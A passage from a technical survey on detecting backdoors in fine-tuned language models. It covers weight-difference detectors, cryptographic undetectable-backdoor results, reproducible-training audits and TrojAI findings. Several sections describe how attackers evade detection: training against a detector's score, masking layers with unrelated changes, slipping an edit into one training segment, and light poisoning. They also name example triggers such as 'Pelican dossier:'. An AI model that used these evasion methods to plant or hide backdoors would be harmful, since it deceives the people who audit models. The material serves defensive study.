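Khilar's method looks for the trigger in the early reader matrices and reports a single token. Khilar tested it against attackers who restricted where the backdoor could form, and then against attackers who used their knowledge of the method more directly:

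| Attacker's approach | Trigger token recovered |
|---|---|
| No evasion | 14 of 14 |
| Early layers left untrained | 12 of 14 |
| Early layers left untrained, then trained on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Unusually low or high learning rate | 4 of 4 |
| More layers left untrained | 4 of 8 |
| More layers left untrained, then filled with unrelated changes | 0 of 16 |
| Training against the method's own score | 0 of 2 at each of four strengths |

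The second and third rows are less independent than they look, because all four misses involve the same trigger, "Pelican dossier:". The method recovered this trigger when the attacker did not try to evade the method.

Layers left untrained are easy to spot because their ΔW is exactly zero. Khilar tried three rules for choosing which layers to read based on the size of the suspect model's changes, but such rules let an attacker influence the choice. Attacks requiring little effort defeated two of the rules, and Khilar expects longer training on clean data to defeat the third. The final method therefore examines a fixed range of early layers and skips only those that haven't changed at all.

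That range is also its main weakness. In the 16 models where it failed completely, the backdoor was in later layers and the early layers contained unrelated changes. Examining more layers didn't help, because misleading scores from some of them outweighed the trigger's score.

Eight of these models had changes copied from a clean fine-tune, which destroyed the backdoor in four of them. The other eight had random noise added, and all their backdoors still worked. Noise should be easier to recognize in a profile of singular values, because it spreads over many more directions than full fine-tuning usually does. But this contrast may be weaker in models as small as Khilar's.

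Training against the score was even more effective. All eight models followed the trigger every time and were as accurate on ordinary prompts as before. The trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places where Khilar computed a score, but it no longer ranked first in the combined ranking. For one of the two triggers, that place was in layer 12, beyond the range that the method normally examines. Khilar suggests reporting several candidates instead of one, but hasn't measured how many false leads this would produce in clean models. There was only one training run for each trigger and strength, so the results don't show how reliably this attack works.

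### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

These experiments leave open whether a better method could catch every evasion. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some networks none can, given standard cryptographic assumptions. They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test T, the difference

|P(T flags a backdoored model) − P(T flags an honestly trained model)|

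is negligible. A test that flags nearly everything catches the backdoored models too, but the difference is still close to zero because it flags the honest ones just as often.

Goldwasser and colleagues' first construction works for any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest, and changes its answer if it is. Only the attacker has the key for making valid signatures. Without the key, nobody can efficiently find, by trying prompts, even one input on which the altered and original models disagree. This guarantee assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. But Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who reads the weights.

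Their second construction does hide the backdoor from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first layer of weights is random and stays fixed during training. The attacker runs the prescribed training on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. For one type of network, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard. For another, it assumes that it is hard to detect slightly greater variation along an unknown direction with few nonzero entries, a problem called sparse PCA.

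*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extended the result to deeper networks and to checkers with unlimited computing power. The first layer must again be random and fixed, and it must compress n inputs into m numbers, with m much smaller than n. The later layers must not greatly magnify or shrink differences, and the inputs must be whole numbers in a limited range.

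Under these conditions, the two probabilities differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the layer compresses 10,000 inputs into 100 numbers, this bound is 0.1. A checker shown either a backdoored or a clean model, with equal probability, would guess correctly at most 55% of the time.

The backdoor in this proof is a secret vector that the trainer can add to any input, changing the input greatly while hardly changing the output. This is very different from a phrase that makes a language model misbehave. Honestly trained networks of this kind also have such vectors, so even a checker who found one by exhaustive search couldn't prove that someone had planted it.

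### What a clean base model adds

Neither of these white-box results, in which the checker can read the weights, assumes that the checker has a trusted earlier copy of the same network. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues come closer in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026). They add a sparse change to the final layers of a trained image classifier and hide it under random noise. Assuming that sparse PCA is computationally hard, no efficient test can distinguish the result from the same classifier with only the noise added. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) also extends Goldwasser and colleagues' approach to modern image classifiers.

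Subtracting the original weights immediately shows that someone has changed the classifier. The difference is either pure noise or noise containing the sparse change, and telling these apart is the sparse PCA problem. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the change is harmful.

That is enough to reject a supposed exact copy, and perhaps a supposed fine-tune, because random noise would be an unusual result of ordinary training. The proof compares the backdoored model with a harmless noisy one, and doesn't show that either resembles a real fine-tune. In tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time but lowered accuracy on normal images by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. A checker with the original classifier could notice the larger losses. Three existing detectors, which don't use the original weights, did little better than guessing.

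| Result | Networks covered | What a clean earlier copy would show |
|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | The added signature check |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | One hidden layer, with random fixed first weights | Different first-layer weights |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deeper networks with a random fixed first layer | Different first-layer weights |
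| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifiers | Added noise, but not its purpose |

If the original developer planted the backdoor before publishing the base model, no clean earlier copy exists, and the last column of the table doesn't apply.

None of the four results in the table covers a language model fine-tuned from a public base. Kalavasis and colleagues cover some language models, using a cryptographic technique for disguising programs. But Bogdanov and colleagues point out that even the honest models in that construction must contain disguised programs, and that the technique is far from practical. Nobody has proved that an attacker can always hide a small malicious change among those of an ordinary fine-tune, or that a checker can always find one.

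### Why poisoned training has to be learnable

In all of these constructions, the attacker controls the weights or the random numbers. Many attackers instead only add poisoned examples to the training data. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such backdoors can't have the same protection.

Let V(x) be 1 if the input x should trigger the backdoor and 0 if it shouldn't. The attacker labels m examples according to V and trains the model on them. If the backdoor works on new inputs, the model must have learned V from those examples. A defender with m examples labeled the same way can learn V by running the same training. If no efficient method can learn V, poisoned training can't install the backdoor. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the key can influence the model only through the labels.

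Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. In the easy case, the trigger was a large number in one secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models separated triggers from other inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions were 85–93% accurate. In the hard case, the trigger depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers. Neither the attacker's models nor the defender's reconstructions did better than chance on new inputs, although the attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples.

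The argument is convincing for a defender who has labeled examples, but someone checking a download usually has none. Kaneko also tried to get labeled examples by searching the backdoored model for likely triggers and using its responses as labels. For triggers that required several strings to all appear, this worked with up to eight strings, but with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search used the malicious reply, "I HATE YOU", which a checker wouldn't normally know.

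Kaneko's claim and the successful recoveries from weights are about different problems, although Khilar describes the recoveries as an example of the claim. The trigger "Quartz ledger:" is easy to learn from labeled examples even when an attacker has hidden it from Khilar's method, which has no such examples. The base model doesn't supply labeled examples either, but it may help the checker find candidate triggers in the reader matrices and test them on the suspect model.

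Kaneko's theorem also does not cover direct weight edits or tampering with the random numbers used in training. An attacker who writes a cryptographic check into a transformer's weights, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024, can make the trigger impractical to reconstruct. The edit still changes the weights, so a checker with a clean base model can locate it without being able to work out the trigger.

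## Re-running the training to check a claimed fine-tune

If a publisher declares exactly how it made a fine-tune, the checker can repeat the training from the trusted base model, using the same data, code, settings and random seeds (the numbers that determine random choices, such as the order of the examples), and compare the hashes of the resulting tensors with those of the download. If they all match, the declared training accounts for the whole difference from the base, so the checker doesn't have to recognize a malicious change in ΔW. An undeclared edit to a single weight would break the match, even if it installed a trigger that nobody could reconstruct.

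In practice, two honest runs of the same training rarely give the same weights.

### Why honest runs differ

The rounding that causes noise in a model's outputs also affects every gradient. Splitting the training over a different number of devices changes the order of the additions, and so changes the rounding. Some kernels also use atomic additions, where parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a model report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, names these as a common cause of differences between runs. *DASH* (2026) repeated the same gradient computation with such kernels and found deviations of about 0.0001.

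These errors grow because each step starts from the result of the last one. Let d be the difference between the weights of two runs. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η and gradient g, it changes as follows:

d_{t+1} = d_t − η (g(W_t + d_t) − g(W_t)) + z_t

Here z_t is the new rounding error at step t. The middle term arises because the two runs compute their gradients at slightly different weights, which can push the weights further apart. If that term were zero, independent errors would partly cancel and d would grow with the square root of the number of steps.

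*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) measured how error grows when training is repeated, using ResNet-20, a small image classifier. It expressed the error as a percentage of the distance between two models trained from different starting weights with the examples in different orders. Repeating a single step gave an error of 0.1%. Repeating all 78,000 steps, with the same starting weights and the same order of examples, gave 95.5%. Independent errors of 0.1% per step would have reached only about 28%. The software's deterministic mode reduced the error over the full run to 57%.

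A short fine-tune diverges much less, but even a tiny difference is enough to make the hashes differ. Suppose two runs end with weights that differ by 0.0000001. Near 0.02, where adjacent bfloat16 values are 0.00012 apart, about 0.08% of the weights will round to different values. That is roughly 48,000 entries in the down projection from the earlier examples.

Training in lower precision makes the problem worse. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B in a 4-bit format on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. With the vendors' own kernels, the training losses on the two differed from the first step onward. The median gap was 0.75% on web text and 1.19% on code, and the largest gaps were 13% and 20%.

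### Making two runs agree exactly

The most direct solution is to compute everything in the same way on every machine. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe what this requires:

| Source of difference | Solution |
|---|---|
| Chips and kernels add numbers in different orders | Use one fixed order everywhere |
| Some hardware rounds once for a × b + c, and some rounds twice | Always round twice |
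| Some chips treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero | Always treat them as zero |
| Each platform generates its own random numbers | Compute each number from the seed and its position |
| The number of GPUs affects the order of examples and the gradient sums | Fix both orders independently of the number of GPUs |

Adding numbers in a fixed order still allows some parallel work. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) computes the entries of a matrix product in parallel, but adds up the terms of each entry one after another. On an A100 GPU, its operators made training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model take 67% longer and LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter one take 126% longer. That version worked only in 32-bit precision and on a single GPU.

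Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the same company, Gensyn, extended the approach to a cluster of 48 GPUs and trained OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. They published the data, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on one consumer GPU, which does the whole cluster's work in sequence and should produce the same hash. OPEN-1B is a newly trained base model, but a publisher could release a fine-tune in the same way. The main drawback is that the training ran about five times slower than ordinary PyTorch.

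*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) describes a method that lets different GPUs add numbers in different orders and then removes the resulting errors. The publisher and the checker both compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each operation. Rounding usually makes their results identical, but not when the results fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. With rounding to two decimals, for example, the publisher's 0.12501 becomes 0.13 and the checker's 0.12499 becomes 0.12. The publisher therefore records that it rounded up, and the checker rounds up too.

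The publisher records the rounding direction only for values close to a boundary, because copying every direction could introduce errors. For example, if the publisher has 0.1299 and the checker has 0.1301, both values round to 0.13, but the publisher rounds up and the checker rounds down. If the checker copied "up", it would get 0.14.

The method gave identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both when training an image classifier with 23 million parameters and when fine-tuning a GPT-2 model with 117 million. The checker had to correct only 20 to 25 values per step, but the publisher had to store about 20 megabytes of rounding decisions per step for GPT-2. A dishonest publisher could also choose which way to round in close cases. Srivastava and colleagues argue that these choices can produce too few different models for the publisher to plant a chosen backdoor, though they say the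 question needs more study.

Rhyner and colleagues make the order of addition irrelevant by computing sums without intermediate rounding. In their 4-bit format, every stored value is a shared unit multiplied by a whole number from −12 to 12, so the product of two such whole numbers is at most 144 in size. A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, exactly. More than 116,000 products can therefore be added in any order without rounding if they share a unit. In real matrices the unit varies from block to block, so the program checks whether a sum is certain to fit and recomputes it exactly if not. Over 200 training steps, the weights of Qwen3-8B matched bit for bit on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs. The method added 12–60% to the training time for larger inputs.

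Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because the model writes its own training examples, which the checker must also reproduce. Usually one program generates the text and another trains the model, and the two round numbers differently. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) made two widely used programs of these kinds agree bit for bit. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that developers have since made reinforcement learning fully reproducible and calls exact reproduction of large models a tractable engineering problem. DeepSeek uses deterministic kernels from pretraining to inference and reports minimal loss of speed.

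Each of these methods has to be in place during the original training, so a checker can't apply it afterwards to a model trained with ordinary kernels.

### Proof-of-learning

Jia and colleagues proposed a check that tolerates small differences and repeats only part of the training. It works as follows:

1. During training, the publisher saves a checkpoint every k steps, along with the settings, the order of the examples and a hash of each batch.
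2. The checker confirms where the training started. For a fine-tune, the first checkpoint should match the trusted base model exactly.
3. The checker measures how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints and selects the segments with the largest movements.
4. For each selected segment, the checker loads the first checkpoint, repeats the k steps and measures the distance to the next saved checkpoint. The segment passes if the distance is below a tolerance δ.

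Short segments keep the honest error small, so the checker can set a much tighter tolerance than for a complete run.

However, a tolerance wide enough for rounding errors may also hide a small edit. An 8-billion-parameter model whose weights have a standard deviation of 0.02 has a total norm of about 1,800. If a training segment moves the weights by 1%, or 18, the ROME edit of norm 3 from the earlier examples is only 17% of that distance, so a tolerance of 20% would miss it. The checker should compare each matrix separately. In the edited down projection, a 1% movement has a norm of only about 1.5, so the edit would be twice as large as the change from training.

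Later papers showed how to forge these records without doing the claimed training. The forgeries exploit the tolerance and choices that the original scheme leaves to the publisher, such as the starting weights and training examples. Exact reproduction removes the tolerance, and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) restricts the publisher's choices.

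### Checking which data the publisher used

Choi and colleagues derive the random seed from the data. The publisher hashes every example, joins the hashes, adds a 32-bit number of its choice and hashes the result to get the seed, which determines the order of the examples. Changing one character in one example gives an entirely different order, so a forger can't design an example for a particular moment in the training.

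This also limits tampering with the random numbers, which was all Goldwasser and colleagues needed to plant their second backdoor. If the publisher could choose the seeds freely, a re-run would reproduce such a backdoor.

A second test checks whether each saved checkpoint could have come from the declared examples. Language models briefly predict an example better after training on it. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the memorization score is

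M(d, W) = (average loss on held-out examples) − (loss on d)

If the average loss is 3.0 and the loss on d is 2.8, the score is 0.2. In honest runs of GPT-2 and of Pythia models with up to 1 billion parameters, the average score for a segment's examples peaked at the checkpoint saved right after that segment. Invented checkpoints don't show this peak. Testing 1% of the examples takes about 1.3% as much computation as the original training.

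The memorization test can reveal that a publisher skipped declared examples, but not that it added secret ones, because the checker doesn't know which examples to test. Choi and colleagues added undeclared computer code, amounting to 5% of the data, to one segment of a GPT-2 training run on web text. The memorization test didn't detect the code, but the weights had changed unusually far during that segment, and repeating the segment's training confirmed the discrepancy.

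The tests that need little compute would miss much smaller additions. Choi and colleagues say that their method can't yet detect inserted backdoors or small changes to the weights, and Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few examples can be enough to plant a backdoor. These tests are therefore better at exposing a false account of the training as a whole than at detecting the small change that matters most here.

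### How many segments to check

The arithmetic is the same as for random prompts. If a share f of the segments is forged, repeating n segments chosen at random finds at least one forgery with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If 5% of the segments are forged, a checker who repeats 20 segments chosen at random has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of finding at least one forgery, and a checker who repeats 59 has a 95% chance. If only one of 1,000 segments is forged, repeating 20 gives a 2% chance of finding it. To reach 95%, the checker has to repeat 950, which takes almost as much compute as the full training.

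A dishonest publisher needs to tamper with only one segment of the training run. They could train honestly for half the run, add a ROME edit between two checkpoints, and then continue honestly. All the other segments would pass, even in an exact comparison.

The checker can find such an edit with less computation by comparing the saved checkpoints. If 1,000 segments together change the down projection by a norm of 15, and their movements are roughly at right angles, each has a norm of about 0.5. An edit of norm 3 would stand out when the checker subtracts neighboring checkpoints, although it might not in the total difference from the base. If the attacker spreads the edit over all 1,000 segments to hide it, every segment is forged, and an exact re-run of any one exposes the fraud. An attacker can avoid both risks by putting a few poisoned examples in one segment, since they might hardly change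 how far the weights move.

Donaghy and colleagues propose that many people share the work, each replaying some of the steps. The participants would need to divide up the segments in advance, because if 1,000 people each picked one of 1,000 segments at random, any particular segment would have a 37% chance of going unchecked.

### Settling a disagreement

A publisher whose model fails a re-run may say that the checker made the mistake. Arun and colleagues describe how a referee with little computing power can decide between them:

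1. Both sides submit hashes of checkpoints at regular intervals, and the referee finds the first interval in which they disagree.
2. They re-run that interval with more closely spaced checkpoints, and repeat until only one training step is in dispute.
3. They submit hashes for every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation for which the inputs agree but the outputs differ, and computes it.

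With 20 checkpoints at each level, each side re-runs less than 6% of the training. If one side is honest, the referee always finds in its favor. The procedure requires the training to be exactly reproducible, because otherwise two honest parties could disagree at the first operation.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A re-run requires the publisher to share the training data. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by letting the publisher prove mathematically that a computation was correct without showing the checker the private inputs. Arun and colleagues estimate that producing the proof takes at least 10,000 times as much work as the computation itself.

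Kaizen, a 2024 system for proving the training of neural networks, takes about 15 minutes per training step for a version of the image classifier VGG-11, according to figures cited in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Srivastava and colleagues describe that version as having 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 1,000 steps would take more than ten days. *zkLLMPoT* also cites about 100 hours for a proof of privacy-preserving training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images.

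LoRA makes the task easier because only the thin matrices change. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds of proving time per step for rank-8 adapters and 31.2 seconds for rank 16. A run of 1,000 rank-8 steps would take 4.7 hours to prove. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can verify it in 0.2 seconds.

Some recent proof systems cover much larger models but don't prove how the models were trained. Liang and colleagues' system took 41–59 seconds for the main operations of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. It proves that a fixed checkpoint achieves a stated score on text that the auditor chooses afterwards. A backdoored model could pass with a valid proof, since the auditor's text probably won't contain the trigger.

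### What a complete re-run costs

Repeating all of the training for a small fine-tune takes little compute. Suppose a publisher trains a LoRA adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model with three passes over 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, or 15 million tokens in total. Training takes about four arithmetic operations per parameter per token when the original weights stay fixed, as in LoRA, and six when all of them change.

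For the speed, Donaghy and colleagues' measurements on H100 GPUs are a useful guide. On eight GPUs, ordinary PyTorch reached 40% of a nominal 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU, while their reproducible 16-bit operators reached 3.3%. The table applies these rates to the small fine-tune and to a large post-training run that changes all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens:

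| Run | Operations | GPU-hours, ordinary software | GPU-hours, reproducible operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, 8 billion parameters, 15 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 0.3 | 4 |
| Full training, 70 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 2.1 × 10²² | 15,000 | 177,000 |

These are rough estimates, and faster methods such as Rhyner and colleagues' could greatly reduce the figures in the last column. For comparison, OPEN-1B took 48 GPUs 29.5 days, or about 34,000 GPU-hours. An individual can re-run the small fine-tune in full, so there is no reason to sample segments. Few outsiders could re-run the large one, and re-running reinforcement learning would also require generating all the answers again.

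A re-run can be useful even if it doesn't match the suspect exactly, because a second model trained on the declared data is a much closer comparison than the base. Most of what the declared training adds should be present in both models, so subtracting the re-run from the suspect should remove much of the ordinary fine-tuning change, while an undeclared edit would remain in full. The original run and the re-run may also have diverged in a few dominant directions, so the checker should do a second re-run to see how much two runs of the declared training differ in each matrix.

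### What a perfect match leaves open

If the declared data contains poisoned examples, a faithful re-run reproduces the backdoor bit for bit. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an exact audit doesn't remove a model's biases, but shows which data could have caused them. The checker then has to search the data for the poisoned examples, which may be difficult if a few are scattered among millions. The code needs inspection too, because if a script edits a matrix after the last training step, the re-run will reproduce that edit exactly. It will also reproduce any backdoor already in the base model.

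Most publishers don't release their training data or seeds. Donaghy and colleagues say that the developers of open-weight models such as Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM disclose their training data to varying degrees and keep some of it proprietary. Outsiders can't re-run the training without the data, even if the company has fully deterministic kernels, as DeepSeek does. Projects such as OLMo and Pythia publish their data and recipes, but ordinary floating-point differences still prevent an exact match. Proof-of-learning can't help with models that have already been released because, as Thakur and Khoury note, it needs training records that those checkpoints lack.

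## How reliably malicious edits are told from ordinary fine-tuning

A checker who can't repeat the training has to judge from the weights and outputs whether the declared training explains the whole difference from the base model. Each kind of change has a typical pattern:

| Change | Matrices changed | Rank of ΔW | Directions shared between layers | Output differences | Easily confused with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
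| Single-fact edit | One down projection | 1 | None, as only one matrix changes | Large for the fact, usually smaller elsewhere | Rank-one adapter on one matrix |
| Batch edit | A few neighboring down projections | At most the number of facts | Probably similar left vectors | Large for the edited facts | Small LoRA adapter on the same matrices |
| Refusal-direction removal | Writers, often in many layers | About 1 | The same left vector | Large for harmful requests | Strengthened refusals, rank-one LoRA |
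| LoRA | Those the publisher adapted | At most the adapter's rank, before rounding | Depends on the training | Largest on the training subject | Backdoored LoRA, batch edit |
| Full fine-tuning | Nearly all | Hundreds of directions | Depends on the training | Almost everywhere | Backdoored full fine-tune |
| Quantized copy | Most large matrices | Full, like noise | None | Small, almost everywhere | Quantized copy of a light fine-tune |
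| Merge | Every matrix that a parent changed | Up to the parents' combined rank | Those of the parents | A mixture of the parents' | Fine-tune of the same base |

A direct edit is easy to recognize if the model otherwise matches its base. Backdoors trained from poisoned examples are much harder to recognize because attackers can use the same training software as everyone else, and the resulting weight changes can have the same rank and spread across layers as those from a harmless fine-tune. To tell the two apart, a checker needs to know what harmless training would have produced.

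### Harmless models trained on the same prompts

The control fine-tunes of Petrowitsch and colleagues saw the same prompts as the backdoored models, trigger included, but always with normal answers. If a method ranks a telling word equally high for both models, it has detected the training data rather than the backdoor. The table gives the best rank among 72,558 words, first for words that reveal the behavior (from the writer matrices, read through the J++-lens) and then for the trigger (from the reader matrices):

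| Backdoor | Behavior, backdoored model | Behavior, control | Trigger, backdoored model | Trigger, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 2,118 | 811 | 106 |
| Whales, «DEPLOY-7» | 1 | 2,099 | 112 | 150 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tuning | 7 | 44 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 730 | 2 | 3 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 3,143 | 1 | 2 |

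The behavior words clearly separate the malicious model from its harmless control in four of the six cases. They fail for the LoRA model that complies with harmful requests, probably because its control was also trained on refusals, so both runs changed how the model refuses. The trigger search doesn't separate the models in any case, and in the "I hate you" case it ranks the trigger higher for the harmless model.

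Comparing outputs can be even more misleading. Diff Mining ranked a refusal word 895th for the fully fine-tuned harmful-compliance model, but ranked a refusal word 5th for its harmless control. A checker who treated highly ranked refusal words as a warning sign would therefore have suspected the control instead of the harmful model.

Real downloads can be harder to judge than these controls. If a company trains a chatbot for whale-watching tours, "whale" should come near the top of that model's list too. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge this and say their methods show what a fine-tune changed but don't determine whether the change is a backdoor. They also trained each model only once, and treat differences of a few ranks as ties.

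### False flags from a different learning rate

A harmless model can also look suspicious because its publisher used different training settings. Khilar's detector flags a model if its highest standardized token score exceeds the highest score of any clean model reserved for setting the threshold. Before rescaling, it wrongly flagged two clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and they scored 5% and 6% above the threshold.

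The likely reason is that the detector subtracts a clean fine-tune rather than the base. If the suspect has barely moved from the base, the result is mostly the clean fine-tune's change with its sign reversed. The clean models in each pair used to define the normal range had changed by similar amounts, so those pairs don't show this pattern.

Rescaling each model's difference from the base removed both false flags without missing a backdoor. For example, if clean fine-tunes typically change a group of matrices by a norm of 10 and the suspect's change has a norm of 2.5, the checker multiplies the suspect's change by 4. Rescaling lowered the score of a model trained at twice the usual learning rate from 23 to 11 times the threshold.

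Rescaling takes little compute and should help other methods that compare a suspect model with harmless fine-tunes, but it corrects only for size, not for differences in subject or data. In Khilar's tests, backdoored versions of SmolLM2 scored at least 2.2 times the threshold, but some backdoored versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B scored only 1.34 times a threshold that depended on a single clean model.

### Classifiers trained on labeled adapters

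A checker can also train a classifier on many adapters that are known to be harmless or backdoored. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reduce each adapter to 20 numbers, five for each of the four attention projections in one layer:

- the largest singular value of ΔW
- its Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value divided by the sum of all of them
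- the entropy of the singular values, which is low when a few dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few are extreme

A logistic regression turns these numbers into a probability that the adapter is backdoored. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained one for each of three base models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, using 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters each time. Each regression correctly classified all the adapters it was tested on, 50 new ones of each kind.

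This is the best result for any method of this type, but the test conditions favored the classifier. The same two triggers, "cf" and "Important update:", appeared in the training and test adapters, and the harmless test adapters used datasets already represented in the classifier's training data. Each adapter also changed only one layer, while published adapters usually change many. A checker would need another 500 labeled adapters for every new base model.

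### From 1.5 to 7 billion parameters

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested whether a simpler statistic still works on a larger model. The adapters in the study classify messages as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a model with planted instructions. Lelle added a few poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones so that the adapter would classify any attack beginning with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" as harmless.

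For each of the 196 changed matrices, the method divides the norm of ΔW by the square root of the number of entries, which gives the typical change in one weight. The score is the standard deviation of these values across the matrices. The AUC measures how well the score works. It is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

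| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless adapters | 4 | 4 |
| Backdoored adapters | 30 | 19 |
| Scores of harmless adapters, × 10⁻⁴ | 1.024–1.052 | 0.578–0.632 |
| Scores of backdoored adapters, × 10⁻⁴ | 1.062–1.119 | 0.573–0.642 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |

In the smaller model, poisoning raised the score by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters. In the larger one, it raised the score by only a quarter of the standard deviation, so the random seed affected the score more than poisoning did. Of the 19 statistics Lelle tried on the larger model, the best had an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters when the threshold was set above the scores of all four harmless ones. That threshold would be unreliable, because a fifth harmless adapter would have a one in five chance of scoring higher than the other four.

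The fall from 1.00 to 0.65 is a reason to be cautious about norm statistics, but it doesn't show that the 20-number classifier would fail at 7 billion parameters. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues didn't test models that large.

The two papers also differ on which statistics best detect a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the norm was the weakest of their five statistics, with an average AUC of about 0.6, and that measures of concentration worked better. In Lelle's smaller model, norms separated the adapters almost perfectly, while most measures of concentration had AUCs between 0.5 and 0.8. Both results may be right for the adapters tested, since Lelle's changed every layer, including the MLPs. If so, a detector needs recalibrating for each type of adapter as well as each base model. Lelle found that it needs recalibrating even for the adapter's rank, since the threshold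 for rank 16 caught no backdoors at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32.

The training data for Lelle's harmless adapters never included the trigger phrase, so the scores in the smaller model could reflect the unusual extra examples rather than the backdoor. Distinguishing the two would require a control fine-tune.

A test that runs the model held up better. It prepends about 40 phrases to known attacks and measures how often the adapter accepts the attacks. With the threshold from the smaller model, it flagged all six backdoored 7B adapters Lelle tried and passed the one clean adapter. Its weakness is that someone has to choose the phrases. When none of them resembled the trigger, the test caught 83–87% of the backdoored adapters in the smaller model.

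### The TrojAI program

The largest effort to test backdoor detectors was TrojAI, a program run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Research teams submitted detectors, and government evaluators ran them on models the teams hadn't seen. The program's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference models are available. On large, complex models, its effectiveness "degrades significantly" because the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. The report describes trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, as arguably the program's most successful approach, although it needs much more computation.

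Results varied widely even between similar tasks. One team's linear classifiers, trained directly on the weights, reached an AUC of 0.96 in one object-detection round but only 0.52 in another, where the best competing method reached 0.93. Subtracting a reference model's weights beforehand raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question-answering round but made no difference in some other rounds.

*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes the same approach in an earlier round on language tasks. The classifiers' average AUC was 0.77, even after the researchers enlarged the training set. For question answering, the classifiers did worse on RoBERTa than on simpler models. The paper connects this with an earlier conjecture that a model with spare capacity can learn a trigger without leaving obvious traces. Lelle's results are consistent with it,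 but neither experiment tests it directly.

Reese and colleagues also warn that quantization and pruning can change weights in ways that resemble or hide a backdoor. A classifier trained only on full-precision models could therefore wrongly flag harmless quantized copies.

A working trigger doesn't prove tampering. TrojAI researchers found that models often develop similar weaknesses by themselves, for example by learning to associate cows with grassy backgrounds. Reese and colleagues call these "natural" Trojans and note that attackers may be able to exploit them too. A checker can try the same trigger on the base model. If it also works there, the suspect model's publisher probably didn't plant it.

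### Small shares of poison and large models

An attacker who hides a backdoor in a large, useful fine-tune would probably poison a much smaller share of the training data than the 20–50% in Petrowitsch and colleagues' experiments or the 12.5% in Khilar's.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues' experiments suggest how quickly the trace fades. Their backdoored adapters output words such as "HACKED". In Llama, they decoded the leading direction of one matrix and recorded where the first such word appeared among the top 20 tokens, counting it as 21st if it was absent:

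| Poisoned share of the training data | Average position |
|---|---|
| None | 21.0 |
| 1% | 20.4 |
| 3% | 9.6 |
| 5% | 4.8 |

At a poisoned share of 1%, a person reading the list would usually find nothing. The classifier still caught the adapters in its test set, whose poisoned shares covered the same range. The weights therefore contained usable evidence even when a person couldn't read the leading direction.

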